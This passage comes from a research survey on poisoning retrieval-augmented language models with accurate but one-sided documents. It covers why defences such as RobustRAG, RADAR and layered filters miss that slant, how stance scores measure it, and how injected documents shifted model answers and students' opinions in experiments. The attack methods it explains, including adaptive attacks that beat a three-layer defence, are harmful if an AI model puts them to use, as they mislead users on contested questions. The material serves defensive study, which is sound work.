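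With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the generator and one poisoned text per question, this version of GRADA reduced the rate of false answers from 55.7 to 3 percent on Natural Questions and from 46.5 to 8.5 percent on MS MARCO, another collection of search queries. Zheng and colleagues assume that poisoned texts are poorly connected and do not form a majority of the retrieved documents. An accurate one-sided document breaks the first assumption because it discusses the same subject in the same terms as the other retrieved documents. Yang and colleagues point out that documents grouped by meaning can take different stances.

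RobustRAG, from *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), does not use similarity. It divides the retrieved passages into small groups and has the model answer from each group separately, so one bad passage can spoil only one answer. To combine the answers, one version of the system extracts the keywords from each, counts each keyword once per answer, and asks the model to write a final reply from the keywords with high counts. If nine answers name Everest as the highest mountain and one names Fuji, the system discards Fuji.

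For some questions, Xiang and colleagues can prove a lower bound on the quality of the method's answer, whatever the attacker writes, as long as the number of malicious passages stays below a limit. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, the system answered 71 percent of questions correctly without an attack, and they could certify a correct answer under attack for 38 percent. Quality here means agreement with a reference answer, so the guarantee can't apply to the car ban, for which nobody can supply one.

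Xiang and colleagues also state that useful clean passages must outnumber malicious ones, since otherwise even a careful human could not get the right answer from the passages alone. Zhou and colleagues found that RobustRAG's rate of false answers on Natural Questions rose from 27 percent when a fifth of the passages were poisoned to 63 percent when three fifths were.

In the car-ban example, three of the top five documents are genuine and two are injected. This satisfies the majority condition, but RobustRAG would probably still fail. On a factual question, the genuine documents mostly support the same answer, so they can outvote the injected ones. On a contested question, the genuine documents disagree, and the injected ones add votes to a side that already has some. Separate answers from A, C, F and G would favour the ban, and only the answer from B would oppose it. The point about disabled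 visitors would appear in only one answer and could fall below the keyword threshold. RobustRAG's reply might therefore be more slanted than an ordinary system's, which would at least have mentioned those visitors.

These conclusions about TrustRAG, GRADA and RobustRAG are based on how the methods work. Yang and colleagues also argue that such methods can miss one-sided evidence, but they did not run any of the three. They compared their own selection method only with random choice and a reranker that favours diverse content. A direct test could contradict these conclusions, most likely because TrustRAG uses the model's own knowledge.

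### Faithful answers from a slanted context

An operator who evaluates the answers instead of the documents may also find nothing wrong. RAGAS is a set of automatic quality measures for RAG systems. One of them, faithfulness, checks whether the retrieved documents support what the answer claims:

faithfulness = claims in the answer that the documents support / all claims in the answer

The one-sided reply about car bans made five factual points: a ban would bring cleaner air, less noise, safer streets and room for trees, and some disabled visitors would need access. Each comes from one of the five retrieved documents, so the reply's faithfulness score is 5/5, or 1. If another model made the same points and added from its own knowledge that removal firms cannot carry their loads on a bus, its fairer reply would score 5/6, or 0.83, because Document E, which made that point, is no longer among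 the retrieved documents. An operator who chose between the two models by faithfulness would choose the one that reproduced the slant more exactly.

The other RAGAS measures that Yang and colleagues discuss do not directly measure stance either. Answer relevance measures whether the reply addresses the question, which it does. Context precision measures whether the retrieved documents are relevant, and all five are. Context recall measures coverage, so it could detect a missing side, but only if someone had already decided which arguments a complete set should contain.

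Measuring faithfulness is still worthwhile because it detects fabrication. But it uses the retrieved documents as the standard for a good answer, and stance poisoning changes that standard.

### A fault in the set

A filter that reads one document at a time cannot solve this problem, however accurate it is. Suppose the top five documents on car bans in the knowledge base had all opposed a ban. Adding document F would then introduce a missing argument and make the answer fairer. In the original example, adding the same document helped turn a divided answer into a favourable one. Because the text of F is identical in both cases, a filter that uses only the text must either accept F in both or reject it in both, and it will be wrong in one of them.

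Perplexity, toxicity, hidden instructions and the truth of individual claims are therefore not reliable signs of stance poisoning. The fault is the four-to-one ratio of documents, which a filter can't detect by checking each document separately. Methods that compare documents avoid this limitation in principle, but they need to compare stances. Wu and Saxena's BiasDef, for instance, examines how stances are distributed across the retrieved passages.

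### Careless attackers

Ordinary filters would catch some of the mistakes that real attackers make. A moderation classifier would stop a document that contains abusive language. An instruction detector might find a command left in the text, and a fact-checker might find an exaggerated figure.

Repetition is probably the mistake that helps filters most. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) describes a filter that clusters documents before retrieval because texts written to target the same question often share phrases or follow a template. If a campaign posted one press release on thirty sites, the copies would form a tight cluster even if every word was true. The Pravda network, which mostly republishes existing material, should also be vulnerable to such a filter.

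A cluster is still poor evidence of bad intent. When thirty newspapers reprint the same news agency report, the copies look just like the campaign's thirty pages. Many health authorities repeating the same well-established finding about a vaccine might look similar too, so a filter that discarded the whole cluster could remove the best evidence. Merging near-identical documents into one is safer, because it reduces the influence of whoever copied the most without requiring the operator to decide who was acting in bad faith. Zheng and colleagues mention the possibility of such merging as their reason for testing GRADA with a single poisoned text.

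According to Mohanty and colleagues, removing exact duplicates made no difference in the PoisonedRAG tests, because no two of the poisoned texts were identical.

Filters may also fail to stop the attacks they were designed for. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen attacks and seven defences. Defences that tried to detect poisoned texts had a negligible effect on most of the attacks. Combining detection with other changes worked better but gave only partial protection.

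Adding more genuine text to the knowledge base had a much larger effect. The basic form of PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62 percent of Natural Questions queries. When Zhang and colleagues added more texts containing the correct answer, its success rate fell to 11 percent, and a larger addition reduced it to 3 percent. Every attack in the benchmark aimed at a fixed wrong answer or a refusal, so these figures do not carry over to attacks that try to shift a model's stance. The result suggests that what else is in the knowledge base can matter more than how carefully an operator inspects each text. For the car ban, however, no text contains the correct answer, and an operator would first have to find out which side had too few documents.

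### Layered and certified defences in 2026

Filters can be combined to offset each other's weaknesses, as in TriShieldRAG, which has three layers. The first screens documents as they enter the knowledge base, the second reranks retrieved documents by how trustworthy they seem, and the third compares answers from three language models made by different companies. Mohanty and colleagues tested it on the full Natural Questions collection of 2.68 million passages. Against the original PoisonedRAG texts, it reduced the attack's success rate from 79 to 1 percent.

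Against an attacker who had adapted to the first layer, the three-layer defence was no better than no defence. The attack succeeded on 62 percent of the questions with all three layers in place and on 56 percent without them. On HotpotQA, it succeeded on 85 percent with the layers and 86 percent without. The later layers did not make up for the failure of the first because they all drew on the same retrieved documents. The three models agreed with each other because they were reading the same poisoned text. Agreement reached 0.96 out of 1 in conditions where the attack succeeded almost every time.

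An attacker with accurate, one-sided documents might not need to adapt to anything. If three models each read the same five documents, four for a car ban and one against, all three are likely to report that the case for a ban is strong. An operator who took their agreement as confirmation would be counting the same slanted evidence three times. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that answering from each passage separately, as RobustRAG does, provides independence, and that using different companies' models does not. But separate answers protect the response to a contested question only if the passages are already balanced.

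Newer certified defences try to provide guarantees with less computation. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, RobustRAG needed eleven model calls per question and took about twelve times as long as an ordinary system. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead forms every possible combination of a fixed number of retrieved documents and represents each combination by its embeddings. It looks for the smallest region of the embedding space that contains more than half of the combinations, and bases the answer on the combination at its centre. When a fifth of the retrieved texts on MS MARCO were poisoned, the attack succeeded 1 percent of the time and the method's accuracy was 71 percent.

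The guarantee requires that more than half of the combinations contain no poisoned document. Five documents form ten pairs. One injected document leaves six pairs untouched, which is enough, but two leave only three, so the guarantee would not cover the car-ban example. Retrieving more documents helps, because ten documents form 45 pairs and two injected ones leave 28 of them untouched.

Even when the condition holds, Tan and colleagues prove only that poisoned documents can move the combined representation a limited distance through the embedding space. Unlike RobustRAG's guarantee, this one does not refer to a correct answer, so in principle it could also apply to contested questions. But texts for and against a car ban lie close together because they discuss the same subject, so the whole shift from a balanced set of documents to a one-sided one might fit within the permitted distance.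 To show that the centre stays among the clean documents, Tan and colleagues also assume that clean and poisoned texts lie apart in the space, which may not be true of accurate documents on the same subject.

*RADAR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example of this mismatch. It has one model write a short answer from each retrieved document, and a second model score how strongly each pair of answers agrees or conflicts. A document gets a high centrality score if its answer agrees with many others, and RADAR tends to discard documents that contradict the central ones. A version for web search also keeps the previous answer and weighs it against new documents, which might slow a sudden change of stance.

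Suppose the short answers about the car ban are a plain yes from A, C, F and G and a plain no from B. The four yes answers agree completely, so their documents share all the centrality and B has none. The reward for keeping B is its centrality multiplied by a factor for its rank, so it is 0. The reward for discarding B is its average contradiction with the other documents, weighted by their centrality, and it equals 1. RADAR would therefore remove B, the only remaining document against the ban, and the generator would receive only the four in favour.

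Real answers would give reasons, and a model might not treat cleaner air and difficult access for disabled visitors as contradictory, in which case the outcome is harder to predict. RADAR's threat model assumes that the attacker wants an answer that contradicts the truth. A lone dissenting document is often forged when the question has a correct answer, but on a contested question it may be the only genuine argument left for the other side.

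## How can one-sidedness be measured when every sentence is true?

A filter that checks one document at a time cannot detect a lopsided set, so researchers need to measure how far a whole set of documents or answers leans. They can label each answer as for, neutral or against and average the labels, or use a passage's embedding to estimate where it lies between the two sides. Neither method depends on finding a false sentence, but both measure which side a text takes, so they can miss a text that misleads by omission.

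### Averaging the answers

Yang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini decide whether each answer supported the position in the question, opposed it or stayed neutral. Support counts as +1, neutrality as 0 and opposition as −1. The stance score is the average of these values over n answers:

s = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

If a system gives six supportive answers, one neutral and three opposed, its score is (6 − 3)/10, or +0.3. A score of +1 would mean every answer was supportive.

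Some questions produce no usable answer, because the model refuses, a moderation system blocks the reply or GPT-5-mini's verdict is unreadable. Yang and colleagues leave these out instead of counting them as 0. Suppose the same system answered 20 questions, with 12 answers for, two neutral and six against, so that its score was again +0.3. If it then refused half the questions in each group, the remaining answers would be six for, one neutral and three against. Counting the ten refusals as 0 would halve the score to +0.15, even though the remaining answers lean as strongly as before.

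Leaving out questions without a usable answer is also risky, because the missing answers might have differed from the others. In one test of Gemma-4-31B, 18 of 210 questions had no usable answer, and the other 192 averaged +0.318. The overall score would have been about +0.20 if all 18 missing answers had opposed the position, and about +0.38 if all had supported it. The model leans toward the position in either case, but the size of the lean is uncertain.

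The labels are also coarse. A yes to a car ban counts as +1 whether it is unqualified or discusses disabled visitors and tradespeople at length, so an answer can lose most of its opposing arguments without changing the score.

GPT-5-mini's labels matched the reference labels on 45 of 50 answers. A model drafted the reference labels and a human then reviewed them. If GPT-5-mini generally rates answers as slightly more favourable than they are, it will raise the scores of both the clean and poisoned systems, and comparing the two will remove most of the error. An error that occurs only in answers written from one-sided documents would not cancel out, and this check could not have revealed it because all 50 answers came from a system without injected documents.

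### What a score near zero can hide

A system that gives ten neutral answers scores 0, and so does one that gives five answers entirely for and five entirely against. Gezici, Lipani and colleagues (2022) dealt with the same problem in *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results*, a study of Google and Bing news results for 57 controversial queries. They measured the slant of a results page as the share of documents for a position minus the share against. By that measure, the five car-ban documents have a slant of 0 before the injection and (4 − 1)/5, or +0.6, after it.

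When these slants are averaged over many queries, a positive slant on one topic can cancel a negative slant on another. Gezici and colleagues therefore also averaged the absolute values. The absolute average shows how far the results lean but not in which direction, so they recommend using both averages. For single answers, the absolute average is the share that take a side, which is 0.9 for the ten answers above. A high value is not necessarily a fault, since some questions deserve a clear answer.

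Political leanings can also cancel out in an overall stance score. In the United States, liberals are mainly the ones who support legal abortion, and conservatives the Cuba embargo, so a search engine that always favoured liberals would lean "for" on abortion and "against" on the embargo. Gezici and colleagues found no significant stance bias in either search engine, but when they recoded the results as liberal or conservative, both engines favoured one side. Someone poisoning a knowledge base for a political cause would probably also support some positions and oppose others, so the overall score might barely change. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by injecting documents that took the same side on every topic, "for" in one set of tests and "against" in the other.

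The score can also stay almost the same when the content of the answers changes. On the clean knowledge base, Yang and colleagues' system scored +0.043. When they gave the generator a more balanced selection of documents and told it to weigh both sides, the system scored a similar +0.033. But GPT-5.4's average rating of how well the answers covered the relevant arguments rose from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5. Two people also rated a smaller sample, and their ratings rose by 0.35 and 0.43 points. GPT-5.4's ratings of the same sample rose by 0.74 points, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

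### Reading stance off an embedding

The polarization score places a passage on a continuous scale without human labelling. Ziems, Held and colleagues used such a score in *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) to test whether search rankings favoured one side. Wu and Saxena use nearly the same method for RAG.

It starts with a few passages that take different sides on one question, known as anchor passages. Wu and Saxena had a language model write eight. An encoder turns each into an embedding, and a standard technique called principal component analysis finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most. This direction is the first principal component, u, a list of numbers scaled to length 1. The polarization score of any passage d is its position along that direction:

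PS(d) = u · E(d)

E(d) is the passage's embedding, and the dot has the same meaning as in the formula for cosine similarity. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, and four anchor passages about the car ban were placed as follows:

| Passage | Side | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaust fumes irritate the lungs | For | (0.2, 1.1) | +1 |
| Some streets gained shoppers after closing to cars | For | (1.0, 0.5) | +1 |
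| Some patients can reach a clinic only by car | Against | (−1.0, −0.5) | −1 |
| Removal firms cannot carry their loads on a bus | Against | (−0.2, −1.1) | −1 |

These points vary most along u = (0.6, 0.8). The first passage scores 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1.1, or +1. A new passage at (0.5, 0.25) would score 0.3 + 0.2, or +0.5, which suggests milder support. The passages also differ in topic (health or business), but that difference is perpendicular to u, so it does not affect the score.

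Wu and Saxena define epistemic bias as the change in this score that the injected documents cause. For the retrieved passages, it is the average score with the injected documents minus the average without them. For the answer, it is the score after the injection minus the score before it.

In the car-ban example, suppose documents A to E score +0.4, −0.3, +0.3, 0 and −0.4, which average 0. The injected documents F and G score +0.5 and +0.3 and replace D and E. The new average is (0.4 − 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.3)/5, or +0.24, so the epistemic bias of the retrieved passages is +0.24. If the answer's score rose from 0.05 to 0.20, its epistemic bias would be +0.15. The definition does not depend on whether a passage is true, although the word "epistemic" might suggest an error of fact.

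### How well the score tracks stance

To validate the score, Wu and Saxena had GPT-5.2 rate 350 passages on 50 questions, using a seven-point scale for how strongly each passage supported or opposed the relevant position. They compared these ratings with the polarization scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the passages in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.91.

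The agreement is strong, but both measures are automatic. Wu and Saxena point out that an earlier study had checked model ratings of this kind against human ones. That study predates GPT-5.2, so it cannot have tested the model that produced these ratings. If the encoder and GPT-5.2 both scored an angry tone as opposition, their scores would agree but still be wrong.

A rank correlation also tests only the order of the passages, but epistemic bias is a difference between two scores, so it depends on the distance between them too. Scores that put the passages in the right order would give a perfect correlation even if most were close together and one was far from the rest. A shift of 0.2 on one question therefore may not represent the same change in stance as a shift of 0.2 on another.

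Wu and Saxena argue that the main direction captures stance because the topic is fixed and only the stance varies, but real arguments for opposite sides usually differ in subject matter too. Supporters of a car ban write about lungs and noise, while opponents write about vans and wheelchairs. In the table above, the two sides are 2 apart and the health and business passages are 1 apart. If the gap between the sides shrank to 0.8, the main direction would run from business to health. The passages about exhaust fumes and patients would then get the same score despite taking opposite sides.

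The correlation of 0.91 suggests that this does not happen often, although an average can hide failures on individual questions. Accuracy also depends on the encoder. Ziems and colleagues tested 124 encoders on sets of eight machine-written passages, four on each side, and checked whether the score separated the two sides. Accuracy ranged from 73 to 95 percent, with a mean of about 86. Random labels would get about 64 percent, because the test accepted whichever sign fitted each question better. Wu and Saxena used the encoder that did best. The score may be less accurate on real web pages, which were closer to neutral than the strongly polarised test passages.

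The test had to accept either sign because principal component analysis can return either u or −u, and both directions capture the same variation. For one question, an operator can determine which direction means support by reading a single clearly supportive passage. Across many questions, a shift of +0.2 on one and −0.2 on another may both be shifts towards support, so averaging them is meaningless unless someone aligns the signs first. The zero point is also arbitrary because the formula does not subtract the average of the anchor passages. This does not affect epistemic bias, which compares two scores for the same question.

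The formula also limits how well the score can separate similar texts. Wu and Saxena show that two passages can't differ more in their scores than in their embeddings. They consider this a useful form of consistency, but it means that if an encoder places "cities should ban cars" close to "cities should not ban cars", their scores must also be similar.

Some debates also fit poorly on a single line. For example, preferring to charge drivers rather than ban them is not simply a halfway position between the two camps. Ziems and colleagues suggest using several directions for such debates, which would give each passage several scores.

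They also tested whether a ranking's imbalance, calculated from these scores, predicted how readers' opinions changed. The prediction was significant only among people who had clicked on at least one article. This is better evidence than agreement with another model that the score measures something that matters to people, but participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been unusual.

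### Tone, framing and omission

Tone and stance can differ, and neither reveals what a text has left out, as these invented examples illustrate:

| Text | Tone | Stance | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a disgrace that children breathe exhaust on the way to school | Negative | For a car ban | People who depend on cars |
| Driving in for a concert is one of the joys of living nearby | Positive | Against a car ban | The harm that traffic does |
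| Two trials found that the drug reduced pain | Neutral | For the drug | Eight trials that found no benefit |
| Cars may not enter from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., and buses will run as usual | Neutral | Neutral | Disabled drivers have no exemption |

The trial summary would get +1 for stance, but so would a fair summary of ten successful trials. The last text would get 0 for both tone and stance, even though it leaves out the fact a disabled driver most needs.

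Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, defines misleadingness as the gap between what readers are likely to conclude from a message and what the evidence supports, so a message can be misleading even if every sentence in it is true. One of Yi's examples is a post with accurate poverty figures that encourages readers to conclude that Donald Trump's policies reduced poverty and Joe Biden's increased it. The post gives too little attention to the pandemic, temporary relief programmes and the choice of poverty measure.

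Yi then tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on claims with a little context but without the full evidence. The models could often work out what readers would conclude, but they were much worse at identifying how a claim misled. They had particular trouble when the cause was an omission, understandably, since nothing in a text marks where a fact is missing.

Omission often works through framing, the choice of which aspects of a subject to emphasise. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of news previews, found that missing background or conditions accounted for 67 percent of misleading cases. Misleading headlines still shared a little over half of their frames with the full context, and the study concludes that omission rarely changes the topic but distorts the perspective.

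A useful measure of one-sidedness has to identify which fact is missing and whether it would change the reader's conclusion. Counting omissions would not help much, because all writing leaves things out. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) used a model to sort omissions in news stories into eight types, such as missing background, missing comparisons and missing viewpoints. Real news was more likely than misinformation to simplify complex issues, play down risks and leave out who was to blame.

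The method in *Latent Causal Void* (2026) partly achieves this by writing out the missing fact as text instead of assigning it to a category. For the slanted car-ban answer, the missing fact might be that removal firms cannot carry their loads on a bus. But such a method has to compare the text with other material on the same subject, and if injected documents dominate that material, the comparison may not reveal any omission. Yi's approach is also limited on contested questions, because it relies on fact-checkers to establish what the evidence supports.

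### Neutral compared with what?

Measuring epistemic bias doesn't require defining a neutral answer, but the baseline includes any slant the clean system already had. A shift from −0.4 to 0 therefore scores +0.4, the same as a shift from 0 to +0.4.

Yang and colleagues measure a defence by how much closer it brings the stance score to 0, which treats an even split as the target. Measuring from the clean system's score instead would hardly change their results, since that score was already +0.043. The choice would matter if the clean system scored +0.3. A defence that restored that score after an attack would have undone the attack completely, but the system's answers would still look biased when measured from 0.

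Gezici and colleagues considered whether to measure search results against equal shares for both sides or against each side's share of the available documents. Suppose a knowledge base holds 100 documents with a stance on car bans, 70 of them in favour. If four of five retrieved documents are in favour and one is against, the share in favour is 80 percent, which is 30 percentage points above an equal split but only 10 above the proportional share. Gezici and colleagues chose equal shares, partly because labelling enough documents to find the true proportions would have cost too much.

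For security, a better reason to avoid the proportional standard is that an attacker can change the proportions. If someone added 100 more documents in favour of the ban, 170 out of 200, or 85 percent, would support it. The same four-to-one result would then seem to give supporters slightly less than their share.

An equal split between viewpoints is a poor standard of balance when the evidence favours one side, as it does on the safety of the HPV vaccine. Gezici and colleagues avoided topics such as whether the Earth is flat, where giving both sides the same space would create a false balance. Ziems and colleagues warn that balancing viewpoints can spread misinformation.

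Neutral documents can also steer readers. Ziems and colleagues give the example of undecided voters who look up factual biographies of the candidates. No biography argues for anyone, but the order in which they appear can still influence the voters.

An operator can avoid relying on a single standard by recording both the clean system's score and the change from it, which requires a measurement from before the attack. If a campaign had already placed its documents by then, the baseline would include their influence, and a later comparison would show only the effect of what the campaign added afterwards.

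## How far do one-sided documents move answers and readers?

Accurate one-sided documents measurably shift a system's answers, even when they are a small minority of the material on a topic. In the most detailed experiment so far, adding seven documents per topic shifted the average answer by about a third of a point on a scale from −1 to +1. There is much less evidence about readers. In one study of 81 students, slanted answers changed some people's opinions, but the researchers had not only made the documents one-sided but also changed them in other ways.

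### From two added documents to seven

Yang and colleagues chose 42 disputed topics, including over-the-counter birth control, standardised tests and electronic voting machines, and asked five questions about each. The genuine arguments came from ProCon, a website that sets out the case for and against contested policies. There were 738 documents in favour and 740 against.

A language model wrote the injected documents, seven for each side of each topic, which makes 588 in all. The researchers never mixed the two sides. Some knowledge bases received only supporting documents and others only opposing ones, with two, four, five or seven added per topic. The poisoning share describes how much they added:

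poisoning share = injected documents / (original documents for or against + injected documents)

If a topic has 30 original documents that take a side and seven are added, the added documents make up 7/37, or 18.9 percent, of the total. Yang and colleagues calculated this share for each topic and averaged the results.

The share counts only documents that take a side on the topic. The whole knowledge base held about 52,000 documents, so the largest injected set, at 294 documents, was less than 0.6 percent of it. That smaller figure makes the attack look easier than it is, because an attacker has to outweigh the existing coverage of the topic. If a topic already had 3,000 documents that took a side, an attacker would have to add about 700 to reach a share of 18.9 percent.

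The stance scores below are for Claude Opus 4.8 as the generator with no defence. Brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Poisoning share | Added per topic | Score with supporting documents | Score with opposing documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | 2 | +0.115 (+0.014 to +0.215) | −0.129 (−0.234 to −0.019) |
| 11.9% | 4 | +0.230 (+0.124 to +0.335) | −0.197 (−0.301 to −0.086) |
| 14.4% | 5 | +0.297 (+0.187 to +0.409) | −0.234 (−0.343 to −0.119) |
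| 18.9% | 7 | +0.373 (+0.260 to +0.483) | −0.325 (−0.429 to −0.215) |

Yang and colleagues calculated the intervals from 5,000 resamples. For each one, they drew 42 topics at random from their list, allowing repeats, and recalculated the score. They drew whole topics rather than individual answers because the five questions on a topic rely on much the same documents, so their answers tend to be correlated. Treating the 210 answers as independent would have made the results look more certain than they are.

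The intervals for neighbouring rows overlap, so the size of each step is uncertain. But the scores moved further with every increase in the number of documents, in both directions, which is unlikely to have happened by chance. They also show no clear sign of levelling off at seven documents.

The clean system already scored +0.043, so the largest shifts were about +0.33 and −0.37. The weakest result is for two supporting documents. Its interval excludes 0 but includes +0.043, so those answers may hardly have shifted from the clean system's score. The comparison with the clean system is also a little uncertain, because Yang and colleagues reused earlier clean answers and had no record of which version of the model wrote them.

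Over 210 questions, a shift of 0.33 equals about 69 answers moving one step, for example from neutral to supportive, or about 35 answers switching sides. Most of the 210 answers kept the same label, unless many moved in opposite directions and cancelled out. Someone who asked a single question would therefore often have received an answer with the same overall stance, though perhaps with fewer opposing arguments.

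### How a fifth of the documents becomes a third of the context

If a topic has 15 documents on each side, adding seven supporting ones raises the supporting share from 50 to 59 percent, which seems too small to matter much.

The retriever increased the imbalance. A random pick of five of the 37 documents would have included 0.9 injected documents on average, but the retriever picked an average of 1.7 in the supporting case and 1.4 in the opposing case. In the supporting case, if the other 3.3 documents split evenly between the sides, about 3.4 of the five, or 67 percent, would favour the position.

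The injected documents probably restated points that were already available to the model, because the sources that supported their claims in the human check were passages from ProCon. The documents seem to have moved the answers by filling more of the five places with one side's points. "Accurate" in this experiment means "faithful to ProCon", since the reviewers did not investigate the claims independently.

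### Five generators

Yang and colleagues repeated the test at the highest share with four other generators, using the same questions and retrieved documents.

| Generator | Supporting documents | Opposing documents | Distance between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.373 (+0.260 to +0.483) | −0.325 (−0.429 to −0.215) | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 (+0.238 to +0.505) | −0.424 (−0.514 to −0.328) | 0.79 |
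| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.435 (+0.321 to +0.543) | −0.353 (−0.454 to −0.252) | 0.79 |
| Llama-4-Maverick-17B | +0.495 (+0.357 to +0.614) | −0.314 (−0.435 to −0.191) | 0.81 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.318 (+0.204 to +0.426) | −0.095 (−0.188 to 0.000) | 0.41 |

The last column is the difference between the two scores. Calculating it doesn't require a clean baseline, which is useful because the only published clean score is for Claude. Both conditions used the same questions, so the difference shows how much the injected documents affected the scores. It was between 0.70 and 0.81 for four of the five models.

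Gemma is the exception, mainly because the opposing documents barely moved its answers. Nine of its 210 replies in that condition were refusals or were blocked by moderation, but these missing answers cannot explain the small effect. Even if all nine had opposed the position, Gemma's score would have been only −0.13.

Part of the explanation may be that Gemma generally tends to agree with the question. The midpoint between its two scores is +0.11, compared with +0.02 for Claude. That tendency would produce this pattern, but so would a judge that reads Gemma's answers as more favourable than they are. A tendency to agree would raise both scores without bringing them closer together, so Gemma also seems to have followed the documents less than the other models did, though the supporting documents still moved its score to +0.318. Yang and colleagues leave the causes to future work.

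All five models had instructions to answer only from the documents. One-sided documents might shift a chatbot's answers less if it can also use what it learned in training.

### When injected passages crowd out the rest

Wu and Saxena gave their generators more freedom, with a prompt that told them to think critically about the passages and form their own conclusions instead of summarising them. They put the 452 controversial questions in WIKI-BALANCE to three older generators: an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a 14-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4.1. For each question they injected one, five or ten passages favouring one side, then repeated the test with passages favouring the other. Each model answered three times from each set of retrieved passages, which reduces the influence of an occasional odd reply.

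All three models' answers moved towards the side the injected passages favoured, by comparable amounts, and moved further when more passages were injected. The answers tended to move most on the questions where the retrieved passages had moved most. GPT-4.1 was about as easy to steer as the small Llama model, and Wu and Saxena conclude that a larger or different model is not inherently more robust. Three models are a small sample for that conclusion, and Gemma's results suggest that some models respond less than others.

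The instruction to think critically did not prevent the shift. It may even have increased the shift, because a model that must reach its own conclusion is less able to answer that opinion is divided.

These injections were mostly much larger than those of Yang and colleagues. WIKI-BALANCE has about ten relevant Wikipedia pages per question, so one, five and ten injected passages make up roughly 9, 33 and 49 percent of the relevant text. The injected passages displaced between 15 and 98 percent of the relevant genuine pages that would normally have been among the top five retrieved, depending on how many passages were injected.

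At the upper end, then, almost all the text given to the model argued one side. Its answer shows whether it supplies the missing arguments from its own knowledge, and apparently it didn't supply enough to keep its answer from shifting. The result doesn't show how the model would weigh two sides if it were given both. Yang and colleagues' experiment is a better guide to that, since on average more than three of the five documents were genuine.

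The genuine texts also differed. Wu and Saxena's were encyclopaedia articles, while the injected passages were persuasive essays, so the attacker may have been the only one arguing a case. In the ProCon material, injected arguments appeared alongside genuine arguments for the other side.

Wu and Saxena measured the shifts with the polarization score, which isn't on the same scale as the stance scores in the tables above. The shifts were smaller on HotpotQA and the Reddit dialogues than on the controversial questions, which fits the idea that an attacker needs an open question to work with.

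Extra genuine text in the context may weaken the effect slightly. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on opinions in *DiscourseFlip*, varying the number of retrieved documents from one to nine. An injected document reached the model for 17 percent of questions with one retrieved document and 42 percent with nine. But the average shift in stance peaked at 20.4 percent with seven documents and fell to 18.0 percent with nine, a drop that Gong and colleagues attribute to the additional genuine text. The drop is small, and the injected documents were tuned for retrieval, so the shift may peak at a different number of documents for ordinary one-sided text.

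### Slant that nobody planted

An accidental imbalance should affect a generator's answers the same way a planted one does. Wu and Saxena's runs without injected passages give this some support, because the average polarization score of the answers was close to that of the retrieved passages. They conclude that the models usually follow the stance of their context and add little bias of their own.

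Similar averages over hundreds of questions are weak evidence that a model's answers follow the retrieved passages. Suppose the passages score +0.3 on one question and −0.3 on another, and the model's answers both score 0. The passages and the answers would both average 0, although the model followed the passages on neither question. The attack results are more convincing because the answers changed when the passages changed and the question stayed the same.

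The clean score of Yang and colleagues has a similar limit. We would expect an average near 0 from a model that follows almost evenly balanced documents, but also from one that ignores the documents and always answers cautiously.

One of their questions shows how hard it is to tell why a single answer leans one way. They asked whether selling birth control over the counter was wise. The answer was supportive when one of the five documents was injected, and also when all five were genuine, with three in favour and two against. The genuine majority could have caused this, the model could already have tended to support the idea, or the arguments in favour may be better. Yang and colleagues note that language models can have their own tendencies on controversial issues, and when these agree with the documents, the answer may reflect both.

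There are few measurements of how far one-sided documents move answers outside the laboratory. Citation counts like those in the Latvian election study don't measure this effect. Measuring it would require comparing the answers with ones written from a different set of sources.

### From slanted answers to changed opinions

A slanted answer does not necessarily change a reader's mind. Gong and colleagues tested this with 81 college students in three groups. The first group asked a clean system four rounds of questions about Joe Biden and four about the basketball player LeBron James. The second did the same with a poisoned system. Both groups rated their opinions before and after on a seven-point scale, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The third group also used the poisoned system, but had to judge whether its answers looked manipulated.

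Opinions in the first group stayed largely stable. In the second group, 51.85 percent of the students moved in the intended direction, which would be 14 out of 27. Gong and colleagues report average shifts of 22.57 percent for Biden and 23.72 percent for James. If these percentages refer to the 0-to-1 scale, each shift equals about 1.4 steps on the original seven-point scale, which is a large change for four rounds of questions.

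This average may cover only the students who moved as intended. If so, the average for the whole group would be about half as large, or smaller if anyone moved the other way. With 27 people in a group, a few unusual students could also change the result noticeably.

The choice of topic also matters, because a student with no strong feelings about LeBron James has little reason to resist a slanted account of him. Someone with a settled view on abortion would probably be harder to persuade. Gong and colleagues compared opinions before and after the session, so the result does not show whether the change lasted.

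The study also doesn't isolate the effect of accurate, one-sided text. The attack used fluent prose and factual evidence, but its designers also tuned the documents for retrieval and for their effect on the model, and it slanted answers to many related questions at once. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that slanted answers can change opinions than that accurate documents alone could have produced those answers.

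*Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by much of the same team, found that people's positions on controversial topics shifted by more than 16 percent after they had used a poisoned system. The team had tuned the documents in that study for retrieval too. The two results agree, but neither is an independent check on the other, because largely the same researchers designed both attacks.

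### Do readers notice?

The third group of students in the DiscourseFlip study gave these verdicts:

| Student's judgement | Joe Biden | LeBron James |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated, and named the intended target | 22% | 7% |
| Manipulated, but named another person or issue | 52% | 41% |
| Normal | 26% | 52% |

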